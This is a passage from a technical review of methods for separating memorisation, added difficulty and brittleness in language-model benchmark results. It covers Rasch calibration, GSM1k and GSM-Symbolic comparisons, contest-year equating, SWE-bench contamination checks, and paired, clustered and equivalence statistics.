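| Medium | 68.6 | 55.7 | 12.9 | 0.55 |
| Hard | 62.5 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.76 |

They argue that a drop caused by difficulty would vary greatly between levels. Under the Rasch model, it would not. If rewriting made every question about 0.6 logits harder, the scores would fall to 68.7%, 54.5% and 47.8%, which is close to what happened. Brittleness of equal size at every level would produce the same numbers, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

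It is also doubtful that surface changes are harmless, because the surface group includes rewording, new numbers and distracting information, all of which can make a problem harder for people. The researchers also report p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the surface rewrites, from a test comparing how often models solved only the original with how often they solved only the rewritten version. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but harder questions would produce a significant result too.

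Their remaining argument is that IRT difficulty describes how likely models are to fail, not how complex a problem is for people, so making questions harder in this sense is itself a robustness test. This builds the circularity into the definition, so any change that makes models fail more often counts as evidence of brittleness, even if the change is a legitimate extra step in the problem.

One of their examples shows why human data would help. The original problem is to find how many times someone must draw ten marbles from a bag of 100, returning them each time, to have a 95% chance of seeing every marble. The rewritten version raises the chance to 99% and specifies which two approximations to use. It is longer and more technical, but it also includes the method, so a student might find it easier.

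A better test would have had the 35-model panel answer the rewritten problems. The researchers could then have placed those problems on the Rasch scale and compared each model's score on them with its score on unaltered problems of equal difficulty. This comparison would show only which models are more brittle than the rest of the panel, but the published drop does not show this.

### How many solvers a calibration needs

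Human exams may use thousands of candidates for calibration, while a panel of language models rarely has more than a few dozen members. Sun and colleagues used 12 open models for most of the 25 benchmarks they calibrated. They chose models from every part of a public ranking, with sizes from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, because solvers of similar ability give little information about items far above or below their level. Each model attempted every question between 4 and 32 times. The team then repeated the calibration, leaving models out one at a time, and concluded that 12 were enough for stable difficulty estimates.

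Repeated attempts explain much of this stability. An answer is most informative about an item's difficulty when the solver has a 50% chance of getting it right. At that chance, 12 models with one attempt each give a standard error of 0.58 logits for a single item, and eight attempts each reduce it to 0.20. The 35 single answers per question in *RIDE* would give about 0.34. A perturbation study mainly needs the average difficulty of each set, and independent errors of 0.58 on 400 items average out to about 0.03. But extra attempts do not add solvers, so if three of the 12 models share a quirk that makes them fail one phrasing, more attempts only measure the effect of that quirk more precisely.

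Leaving one solver out cannot reveal a weakness that all the solvers share. Patel and colleagues removed each of their 47 configurations in turn, recalibrated all the items and estimated the missing configuration's ability from the new parameters. Each estimate was within 0.063 logits of the original. This is strong evidence that no single configuration determines the scale. However, the 47 configurations come from only 22 models, so removing one often leaves the same model in the panel at another reasoning setting.

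The Rasch model also suits small panels better than the two-parameter model, which has to estimate twice as many values per item. In the *RIDE* comparison, the two-parameter model predicted held-back answers less well than the Rasch model in most set-ups and about as well in the best one. Since altered items may differ in discrimination, a researcher with a small panel can fit the Rasch model and then repeat the test under several assumed discriminations, as Meng and colleagues did.

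Calibration can also guide the writing of new items. Sun and colleagues built BenchFill, a program that uses a language model to rewrite existing questions toward a chosen difficulty. The panel attempts each candidate, and the program estimates its difficulty while holding the panel's abilities fixed, then keeps the closest match. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen questions were on average 0.005 from their targets, compared with 0.048 for a simpler search with the same budget. A researcher could use the same method to write altered questions as hard as the originals.

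That precision is probably overstated, because the search can try more than a hundred candidates and picks the one whose estimated difficulty is closest to the target. Some of the chosen questions will have reached the target partly through lucky or unlucky answers, which is the selection effect that Engstrom and colleagues found in ImageNet-v2. The panel's ability estimates also come from public benchmarks, and if recall inflated them, every new question would look harder than it is. A second panel that had no part in the search could check the chosen questions for the selection effect. To check for inflated ability estimates, the second panel's own estimates would have to come from questions it had never seen.

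## Testing on new questions that were never altered

Models that have already seen a benchmark's questions can distort its calibration. A researcher can avoid this by testing models on new, unpublished questions that are not altered copies of published ones.

Perturbed items are less suitable for this purpose. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out in *MathArena* that an altered problem relies on the same reasoning as the original, so a model that has learned the original's solution may keep some of its advantage.

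### The four-cell design

A researcher who has new questions can alter them in the same way as the benchmark questions. This produces an unaltered and an altered set of both the old and the new questions. Comparing these four sets in pairs separates the effect of familiarity from the effect of the alteration.

| Comparison | What a gap measures |
|---|---|
| Old unaltered minus new unaltered | How much familiarity raised the original score |
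| Old unaltered minus old altered | The usual perturbation drop, with all causes mixed |
| New unaltered minus new altered | Brittleness plus any added difficulty, without familiarity |
| Drop on old questions minus drop on new ones | The familiarity that the alteration removed |

The last comparison works because brittleness and added difficulty should lower scores on old and new questions by about the same amount, so subtracting one drop from the other cancels both effects.

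In an invented example, a model loses 12 points when a researcher alters the benchmark's questions:

| | Unaltered (%) | Altered (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old questions | 88 | 76 | 12 |
| New questions | 77 | 75 | 2 |

The same alterations lower the model's score on new questions by only 2 points. The other 10 points of the drop on the old questions come from lost familiarity, and the model scores about 77% on questions it has not seen.

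Another invented model has the same scores on the old questions but a different one on the new, unaltered questions:

| | Unaltered (%) | Altered (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old questions | 88 | 76 | 12 |
| New questions | 87 | 75 | 12 |

Familiarity raises this model's score by about one point, and the alterations lower it by 12 points whether or not the questions are new. The researcher still needs a difficulty control before calling this brittleness. If people score 90% on the new questions and 89% on the altered versions, difficulty accounts for one of the 12 points and brittleness probably accounts for the other 11.

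The design needs many questions. With 400 in each set and scores near 80%, each score has a standard error of 2 points, and the difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 4. A test of this size would probably detect the 10-point difference in the first example but could not distinguish a 4-point difference from noise.

The new questions need to be as hard as the old ones. If they are 5 points harder, comparing the unaltered sets will make those 5 points look like familiarity with the old questions. Comparing how much scores drop when each set is altered is less affected by this error, because the extra difficulty lowers both the altered and unaltered scores on the new questions.

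Some benchmarks already include part of this design. MATH-Perturb separates training problems from test problems, which lets researchers compare more familiar originals with less familiar ones. GIM's private problems will serve as new questions once models have trained on its public ones.

### How the GSM1k questions were written

GSM1k is a set of new, unaltered questions for comparison with GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created it for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* to find out how far leaked questions had raised models' scores. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on annotators in the United States, who wrote, solved and checked the questions and could not use language models.

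Each writer saw three GSM8K questions with a given number of solution steps and had to write a new question with the same number. The new question could use only the four basic operations, needed a positive whole number as its answer and could not paraphrase the examples. One GSM8K question asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week. One of the new questions, which resembles it mainly in style, asks at what price Lee must sell six shares, bought at $40 each, to make $24.

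The writers produced 2,108 questions. Other annotators solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any question on which the answers differed. That left 1,419, and a quality audit reduced them to 1,375. The new questions tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so Zhang and colleagues removed another 170 to match answer sizes more closely, leaving 1,205 questions.

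They acknowledge that this matching is approximate. They counted steps from the calculations marked in GSM8K's solutions, but some solutions are marked inconsistently. If marks are missing, the old questions look shorter than they are, so the new ones written to match them will be too easy. Questions with matched answers can also differ in their intermediate arithmetic. One GSM1k question has an answer of ordinary size, 215, but the solver must add the prices of seven garments, all ending in 99 cents, take off 15% and add $123.26 for shoes.

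To check whether people could tell the two sets apart, the team showed annotators five questions at a time, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for finding the odd one out. The 19 annotators, none of whom had written questions, succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance. Even if it is real, it would mean the annotators recognised the GSM1k question only about 2% of the time and guessed otherwise. This is good evidence that the styles match, but questions in the same style can still differ in difficulty.

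### What 14 annotators could have detected

Zhang and colleagues tested difficulty more directly by asking 14 people to solve as many GSM8K questions as they could in 15 minutes, with a reward for each one solved. They then repeated the exercise with GSM1k. People solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions (standard deviation 0.93) and 4.36 GSM1k questions (standard deviation 1.11). The researchers conclude that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8K, or slightly easier, and that difficulty probably does not explain substantial drops in models' scores.

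The test was too small to support that conclusion by itself. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√((0.93² + 1.11²) / 14) = 0.39 questions

The observed difference of 0.29 questions is smaller than its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 fewer questions solved on GSM1k to 1.1 more. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap was at least about 1.1 questions, more than a quarter of the GSM8K average. If the same 14 people took both tests and their scores on the two were correlated at 0.5, the detectable gap would be about 0.8 questions, or a fifth of that average.

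If GSM1k were hard enough to lower people's accuracy from 85% to 77%, matching the biggest model drop, and they worked at the same pace, they would solve 4.07 × 77/85 = 3.69 questions, or 0.38 fewer. With 14 independent results per set, the test would detect this difference about one time in six. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 110 people per set.

The team also tested two language models trained only on text from before GSM8K existed, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. These models were too weak for the comparison to show much. GPT-2 XL, for example, solved 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k.

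### Which models dropped on GSM1k

The other models give better evidence about difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested 63 of them in 2024, all now old. Each prompt contained five solved GSM8K training questions. From GSM8K to GSM1k, the changes in score ranged from a drop of 8.0 points to a gain of 3.8, with an average drop of about 2 points. Seventeen models did significantly worse on GSM1k (two-sided test, 5% level), and 11 scored the same or slightly higher. The last column of the table gives the drop with a different prompt, whose solved examples did not come from GSM8K.

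| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) | Drop with the other prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
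| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | −3.8 | 0.1 |

Math-Shepherd and Claude 3 Opus had similar scores on GSM8K, but on the new questions in GSM1k, Math-Shepherd lost 7.2 points and Claude gained 2.2. If GSM1k were 7 points harder for every model at this level, Claude would have lost points too. Difficulty could still explain part of the gap if the new questions contain something that is harder for small models than for large ones, such as prices with cents.

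Results for individual models depend heavily on the prompt. With one prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B seemed to do better on the new questions, but it solved only about a fifth of either set. With the other, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and 69.6% on GSM1k, one of the largest drops in the study, while Phi-3-medium's drop disappeared. Zhang and colleagues found that the same families of models, notably Phi and Mistral, tended to drop with both prompts, so their conclusions about families are safer than those about single models.

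The strongest models showed little or no drop. The team suggests that these models either reason well enough to solve new questions even if they have seen the old ones, or come from developers who were more careful about contamination. The team favours the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral seems unlikely to have taken special care with just one model.

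But a strong model also gains less from memorising. If two models have each memorised the answers to 10% of a benchmark and can work out 50% and 93% of the rest, memorisation raises the weaker model's score by 5 points and the stronger one's by 0.7. GPT-4o's flat result could therefore occur even with enough contamination to cause a clear drop in a weaker model.

### Signs of memorisation

Zhang and colleagues looked for separate evidence of contamination by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. They averaged the log-probability per character so that they could compare models that split text differently. The rank correlation between this average and each model's drop on GSM1k was 0.36 (p = 0.03), which accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ranks.

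Several models didn't fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the questions the lowest probability and its instruction-tuned version assigned them the highest, but their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models assigned the questions high probability, but their scores hardly dropped. Their developers had published the training data and found a few GSM8K examples in it. Math-Shepherd assigned the questions fairly low probability, though its score dropped a lot. Its training used a reward model that scores individual solution steps, and the team suspects that this leaked GSM8K's reasoning without its text.

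They conclude that contamination is probably not the whole explanation. Developers may also train on questions written to resemble a benchmark, or choose the version of a model that scores best on it. The probabilities are also an imperfect sign of leakage, because a model trained on many ordinary word problems would also assign high probability to GSM8K's text. Measuring the probability of the GSM1k questions as well would help tell this effect from leakage, since training on ordinary word problems should raise both.

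A drop also did not mean that a model could only recite. Phi-2 lost 6.3 points but still solved half of the new questions.

GSM1k gives a rough idea of how much lost familiarity contributes to the drops on GSM-Symbolic. Długosz and colleagues found a significant drop on GSM-Symbolic for eight models, five of which were also tested on GSM1k: phi-2, gemma-2b, gemma-7b-it, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. These five lost an average of 10.3 points on GSM-Symbolic and 3.6 on GSM1k. Lost familiarity might explain about a third of their drop on GSM-Symbolic, and larger numbers and brittleness the rest. The true share could be higher, because choosing models with significant drops exaggerates the GSM-Symbolic average. The two studies also used different prompts.

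### Contest problems newer than the model

Maths contests supply new problems every year, and their organisers check that the problems are original. A model whose training ended before a contest cannot have seen that contest's problems, although it may have seen similar ones. Balunovic and colleagues tested more than 50 models, all now old, on 2025 contests, giving each model four attempts at every problem.

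They also compared the models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American contests, AIME and HMMT. Contests vary in difficulty, so the researchers used the human contestants' results to link the two years. In an invented example, the top tenth of contestants scored at least 60% in 2024 and at least 50% in 2025. A model that scored 50% in 2025 did as well as the top tenth, so it should have scored about 60% in 2024. If it actually scored 75%, its 25-point gap splits like this:

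75 − 50 = (60 − 50) + (75 − 60)

25 = 10 + 15

The contest was 10 points harder in 2025, and the other 15 points may come from familiarity with the 2024 problems. Exam researchers call this method equipercentile equating.

On AIME 2024, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than the human results predicted, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and so less likely to appear in training data. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that most leading models were contaminated with AIME 2024.

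The method assumes that the contestants were equally good in both years. If the 2025 contestants were stronger, that year's problems would look easier than they were, and the method would overstate the contamination. The method also assumes that the same changes make problems harder for people and for models. The models' average accuracy on the 2025 contests was 68.6% in number theory but 48.8% in combinatorics. Replacing three number theory problems with three combinatorics problems in a 30-problem contest could lower the models' average accuracy by about 2 percentage points, even if contestants found the two contests equally hard.

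The contests are also short. For a score near 50% on AIME, the published margin of error is about 9 points. That figure assumes that the four attempts at each of the 30 problems are independent, but a model often succeeds or fails on all four. If it always did, the margin would be 18 points, so an excess of 10 points for one model is weak evidence. Other models show the same excess, but they all answered the same problems, so their results are not independent. QwQ's excess of 40 points is too large for these objections to explain.

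Models trained before both contests would be a good check of the method because their scores should match the human prediction, but models that old score too low for the check to be informative. GPT-4o, for example, solved 11.7% of AIME 2025.

New contests can still include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem. Most of these were among the easier problems, and the researchers think the overlap did not affect the overall results.

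By 2026, these contests had become too easy for the strongest models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the follow-up to MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026. Comparing scores between years can no longer show much at that level, because a contaminated model and an uncontaminated one would both score nearly 100%.

Two harder replacements, Apex and ArXivMath, lack the features that made the comparison possible. Apex consists of 12 contest problems that no model solved when the researchers selected them in August 2025. Selecting problems this way produces low scores by itself, so an ordinary old contest is not a fair match for Apex. ArXivMath draws its questions each month from the abstracts of new research papers. GPT-5.5 solved 74% of them, but no contestants take these questions, so there are no human scores for checking whether one month's set is harder than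 another's.

The same platform also includes BrokenArXiv, a test made of new questions that have been altered. The researchers take statements from recent abstracts, change them to make them false, and ask models to prove them. A model passes if it answers that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. To measure the effect of the alteration, the researchers would also have to ask the models to prove the original, true statements.

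### Software tasks with and without a published fix

Software-repair benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because their tasks are bugs that developers have already fixed in public code. A model trained on a later copy of the code may have seen the fix. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known of these benchmarks, because of this concern.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks in existing benchmarks whose fixes a model had probably not seen. They first tested whether a model had trained on a project by giving it the start of distinctive pieces of the project's code and counting how often it completed them exactly. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If so, they counted the task as contaminated. On three open models with known training data, the method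 separated contaminated from clean tasks with an AUC of about 0.9. Every closed model they examined appeared to have trained on all the projects in the two benchmarks they studied, so for those models the split depended mainly on the second check.

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified has an estimate of how long the fix takes. The table shows results for the coding system TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed, an older entry that led the published ranking in October 2025.

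| Estimated time for the fix | Share of all tasks (%) | Share of clean tasks (%) | Solved, all tasks (%) | Solved, clean tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 38.8 | 32.8 | 87.1 | 84.2 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 52.2 | 52.3 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8.4 | 14.4 | 45.2 | 36.0 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.6 | 0.6 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 78.8 | 74.7 |

The 174 clean tasks include a larger share of long ones, which lowers the overall score without any contamination. If the clean tasks had the same mix of lengths as the full benchmark, the system would have solved 77.6% of them:

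78.8 − 74.7 = (78.8 − 77.6) + (77.6 − 74.7)

4.1 = 1.2 + 2.9

The mix of lengths therefore accounts for 2.9 of the 4.1 points. By the same calculation, it accounts for 3.8 of 6.7 points for the second-place system, which used Claude 4 Sonnet.

Wu and colleagues emphasise the tasks that take one to four hours, where all ten leading systems lost more than 20% of their original score. They conclude that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. But the top system's loss amounts to about two tasks, since it solved 9 of 25 clean tasks and would have solved about 11 at its original rate. The ten results are also not independent, because seven of the systems used Claude 4 models and all ten were scored on largely the same few tasks.

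The clean tasks may also be harder than others with the same label. Many are clean because developers later rewrote or removed the fix, and code that needs repeated rewriting may be harder to repair. Giving both groups to engineers who don't know the projects would test this.

The mix of difficulty doesn't explain the drop on the 128 Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in the coding system SWE-agent, solved 28.9% of all the tasks but 20.7% of the 58 clean ones. Restoring the original mix of difficulty raises the second figure only to 20.9%. The model solved 25 of the 70 contaminated tasks and 12 of the clean ones, a gap of 15 percentage points, or almost two standard errors.

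Wu and colleagues also report that the loss on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 42.5% of the original score for models from 2023 to 5.2% for models from 2025, which they attribute to better generalisation. Weak models have larger relative losses, as in *RIDE*, so some of that improvement would appear even if difficulty were the only cause. If the clean tasks were half a logit harder for every model, a model that solved 10% of all tasks would solve about 6% of the clean ones, a relative loss of 37%. A model that solved 80% would fall to 71%, a loss of 11%.

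## Analysing a matched comparison

A matched comparison gives a model's score on each of two sets of items. Scores vary even when the match is perfect, so a researcher has to decide what a robust solver would have scored before treating the gap as brittleness.

### What a robust solver should score

Ivanova and colleagues, who criticise GSM-Symbolic, treat every answer as a coin toss with one fixed success rate per model. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who created the benchmark, instead expect a solver to get all versions of a question right or all of them wrong. They give the example of a pupil who can answer all grade-school questions and no high-school ones. On a test with ten of each, the pupil always scores 10. A solver with a 50% chance on each question would also average 10, but with a standard deviation of 2.2.

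The table shows what each view predicts for Gemma2-27b-it, a 2024 model that averaged 88.3% over the 50 versions of GSM-Symbolic.

| | All or nothing | One fixed success rate | Gemma2-27b-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score between versions (points) | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Chance of solving a version after solving another version of the same question (%) | 100 | 88 | about 93 |
| Chance of solving a version after failing another (%) | 0 | 88 | about 56 |

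The two percentages in the last column are estimates from the published standard deviation. They assume that each template has its own success rate. If p is the average rate and V is the variance of the rates between templates, then for 100 templates:

(standard deviation)² = 100 × (p(1 − p) − V)

6.55 = 10.33 − 100V, so V = 0.038

The chance of solving a second version after solving a first is p + V/p = 0.883 + 0.043, or 93%. The standard deviation is estimated from 50 versions, so it is uncertain by about 10%, and the true chance could easily be 91% or 94%.

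These versions change the numbers as well as the names, so arithmetic slips cause some of the failures. Versions that change only the names avoid harder arithmetic, but Gemma2-9b still sometimes failed a renamed question after solving the original, and Mirzadeh and colleagues report a similar pattern for other models. They take this as evidence against true reasoning. But a model has to redo the arithmetic for each renamed copy and can slip on one of them, as people do. They accept that people vary too, though they believe the variation is extremely small on such simple questions.

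A realistic null model, which describes how a robust solver would behave, gives each question its own success rate and assumes only that this rate is the same for the original and altered versions. The mixed-effects regression on GSM-Symbolic makes this assumption. Under it, a single failure on a renamed copy does not prove brittleness, but a lower average over many copies may.

The choice of null model also determines whether a drop counts as significant. Gemma2-27b-it scored 92.0% on the 100 originals, 3.7 points above its average on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the 92.0% as exact, which makes the drop about ten standard errors. If both scores are uncertain samples of independent answers, as Ivanova and colleagues argue, the drop is 1.1 standard errors. If the originals are instead treated as one more version of the same test, their score is 1.4 standard deviations above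 average, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about one time in 13. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions and leave the choice of assumptions to the reader.

The dispute matters less when the drop is large. For GSM-NoOp, another set, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement to each question that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted those five from the total. Ivanova and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM-NoOp was significantly lower than on the original questions for all 25 models they tested, though those models are now old.

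Researchers can also measure how much a model's answers vary when nothing relevant has changed. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studies language models that grade other models' work, sends the same prompt twice and subtracts the disagreement between the two answers from the disagreement between answers to reworded prompts. *Compared to What?* (2026) adds a stricter reference, a harmless paraphrase. Some of its changes to medical prompts affected answers more than repetition did but no more than paraphrasing did. If a model always chooses the most likely next token, repeating the prompt usually gives the same answer, so only the paraphrase is informative.

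### Points and logits

Because equal shifts in logits cost different numbers of points, comparing drops in points can mislead. Suppose an alteration makes every question 0.5 logits harder:

95% is 2.94 logits, and 2.94 − 0.5 = 2.44, which is 92.0%

60% is 0.41 logits, and 0.41 − 0.5 = −0.09, which is 47.6%

The first solver loses 3 points and the second loses more than 12. If the first is a group of people and the second is a model, subtracting one drop from the other leaves a residual drop of more than 9 points, even though the alteration was equally hard for both.

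The choice of scale can also reverse a comparison between two models. The table uses the published scores on GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic (%) | GSM-NoOp (%) | Drop (points) | Drop relative to the first score (%) | Drop (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.3 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 34.1 | 68 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 34 | 2.39 |

Mistral loses slightly more points than GPT-4o and twice as large a share of its score, but GPT-4o loses more on the logit scale. The drop in points shows how many more mistakes a user would see. The logit scale is better for judging whether the change was a bigger obstacle for one model than for the other, provided that the Rasch model fits.

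Logits are unreliable near 100%. On 100 questions, a model that makes five mistakes scores 2.94 logits and one that makes two scores 3.89, so three lucky answers can look like a large difference in ability. A few wrong entries in the answer key also distort logits in this range, because they stop even a perfect solver from reaching 100%. It is safest to call one model more brittle than another only if both scales agree, or if the two models had similar scores before the alteration.

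### Pairing, clustering and repeated tests

When every altered question has an original, the researcher can compare them pair by pair. In an invented test of 400 pairs, a model solves 336 originals (84%) and 320 altered versions (80%). It solves only the original in 30 pairs and only the altered version in 14. In the other 356 it solves both or neither, and these say nothing about the direction of the change. McNemar's test, the usual choice for paired right-or-wrong answers, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

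(30 − 14) / √(30 + 14) = 2.4

A value of 2.4 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If the researcher ignores the pairing, the same 4-point drop is only 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. A comparison with new, unrelated questions can't use pairing, so it needs larger sets.

A test that treats variants of one template as independent overstates the evidence. Gemma2-27b-it answered 5,000 variants, but given the variation between templates estimated above, they carry about as much information as 260 unrelated questions. The standard error of its average is about 2 points, but treating all 5,000 as independent gives less than half a point. The usual remedy is to resample whole templates, as Długosz and colleagues did. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, does the same for any group of related answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition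 Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples all paraphrases of a question together, and cites an estimate that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for data that are paired, clustered or both, and for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference.

Testing many models creates false alarms. If 25 robust models each take an independent test at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a significant drop is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/25 = 0.002, the next below 0.05/24, and so on until one fails. The correction has to cover every comparison the researcher ran, including those left out of the paper. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) combines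 pairing and clustering in one regression for any number of models and also recommends correcting for multiple comparisons.

The researcher should fix these choices before seeing the results. *JudgeSense* is unusually open about when its own choices were made. Its main measure and one decision rule predate the full experiment, but its plan for multiple comparisons dates from about seventy minutes after the first complete set of results.

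### Showing that a drop is absent

A non-significant drop may only mean that the test was too small, as with the 14 people who compared GSM1k with GSM8K. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest effect each of its tests had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 times the standard error. If a model scores 87% on GSM-Symbolic's 100 original questions, an unpaired test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the drop is at least 9 or 10 points.

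To show that a drop is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest drop that would not matter, and tests whether the true drop lies inside it. The standard method runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, which amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin. The table applies a margin of 3 points either way to three invented results.

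| Drop (points) | Standard error (points) | 90% interval (points) | Significantly different from zero? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | −1.5 to 2.5 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | −3.9 to 4.9 | No | Not shown |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | Yes | Yes |

The first two results show the same drop, but only the one with the smaller standard error supports a claim that the model is robust. The last drop is real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of English and Korean puzzles of calibrated difficulty, gives a similar result. Four models' scores differed significantly between languages, by up to 4.8 points, but all 12 models that scored above the floor passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

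A margin of 10 points would be too wide for most perturbation studies, since it would include, for example, Gemma2-9b-it's published drop of 7.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies its margin of 5 points by comparison with the gaps of 30 to 48 points between its groups of models, and repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7. Researchers have to set the margin before they see the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculated its margins from the results, so it presents them only as bounds on how large an effect could be. The same margin in points also allows a larger shift in difficulty at some scores than at others. Three points allow a shift of 0.5 logits at 95% but only 0.12 at 60%.

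Showing that a model is equally accurate on the original and altered versions takes many questions. If the two versions get different results in 11% of pairs, as in the example of 400 pairs, and the true drop in accuracy is zero, it takes about 1,050 pairs to have an 80% chance of confirming that the drop is within 3 points. Unpaired sets would need about 2,800 questions each. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of whether shrinking a model harms its accuracy, states in advance that it will not treat a failure to find a difference as equivalence.

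### Errors that matching introduces

Matching can remove the effect that the researcher wants to measure if it controls for something the perturbation acts through, such as the length of the model's own answer. Suppose that, with either wording of the questions, a model is right 90% of the time when its answer is short and 60% when it is long. It gives short answers to 80% of the original questions, but a harmless rewording reduces that share to 50%. Accuracy falls from 84% to 75%, yet a comparison matched on answer length shows no difference.

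Originals: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84

Reworded: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75

The rewording caused the extra long answers, so the whole 9-point drop was brittleness. Comparing short answers with short ones and long with long wrongly makes the drop vanish. This mistake is easy to make because answer length is easy to record and tends to rise with difficulty. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, found rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.57 between the length of a model's solutions and the share of other models that failed the problem. It is safer to control only for features of the question, which are fixed before the model answers. Using item difficulties calibrated on brittle models can introduce the same error.

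Even question length can be the wrong thing to control for when the perturbation is an added irrelevant sentence, because the extra length is part of the perturbation. A regression on length might attribute the whole drop in accuracy to the longer text. A better control would add a plainly harmless sentence of the same length.

The opposite error is to leave some difficulty unmatched. A researcher can estimate how much unmatched difficulty would explain the result. If a model scores 80% on the controls and 77% on the altered items, a mismatch of 0.18 logits would account for the whole residual drop. The two sets of unaltered problems in GIM typically gave ability estimates about 0.13 logits apart, so a mismatch of that size is quite plausible. A residual drop from 80% to 60%, however, would require a mismatch of almost a full logit.

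A third danger is discarding so many items that the rest are unrepresentative. Suppose only 90 of 400 altered questions have an original with the same number of steps and a similar length, and most of the 90 need two steps. A one-point drop on them is weak evidence about questions that need more steps. Matching on noisy human ratings can do further harm, because some of the surviving items match only through errors in their ratings.

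The way test items are selected can also favour those the model fails. *LPDS* (2026) searches for harder versions of GSM-Symbolic's questions that keep the same logic. After six rounds, median accuracy over the 100 templates fell to 0% on the selected versions, while it fell much less on the same number of versions drawn at random. Such a search is useful for finding weaknesses, but its score does not measure accuracy on ordinary variants.

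Researchers can check the procedure by running it where the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this by comparing two samples from the same model, where its method should find no difference. In a perturbation study, the researcher could split the unaltered questions at random, label one half "altered", and apply the same matching and statistics.

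### Harder items get less consistent answers

All these methods treat difficulty and brittleness as separate quantities that add up to the drop. Bao and colleagues report evidence that the two are linked. They took 500 problems from each of two collections of competition maths and had a language model rewrite each problem in seven ways intended to keep its meaning, such as reordering the facts, presenting it as a dialogue or translating it into Chinese. Another automatic check judged whether the versions were equivalent. They measured a model's inconsistency as the share of the 21 pairs of answers that disagreed, and a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that failed the original.

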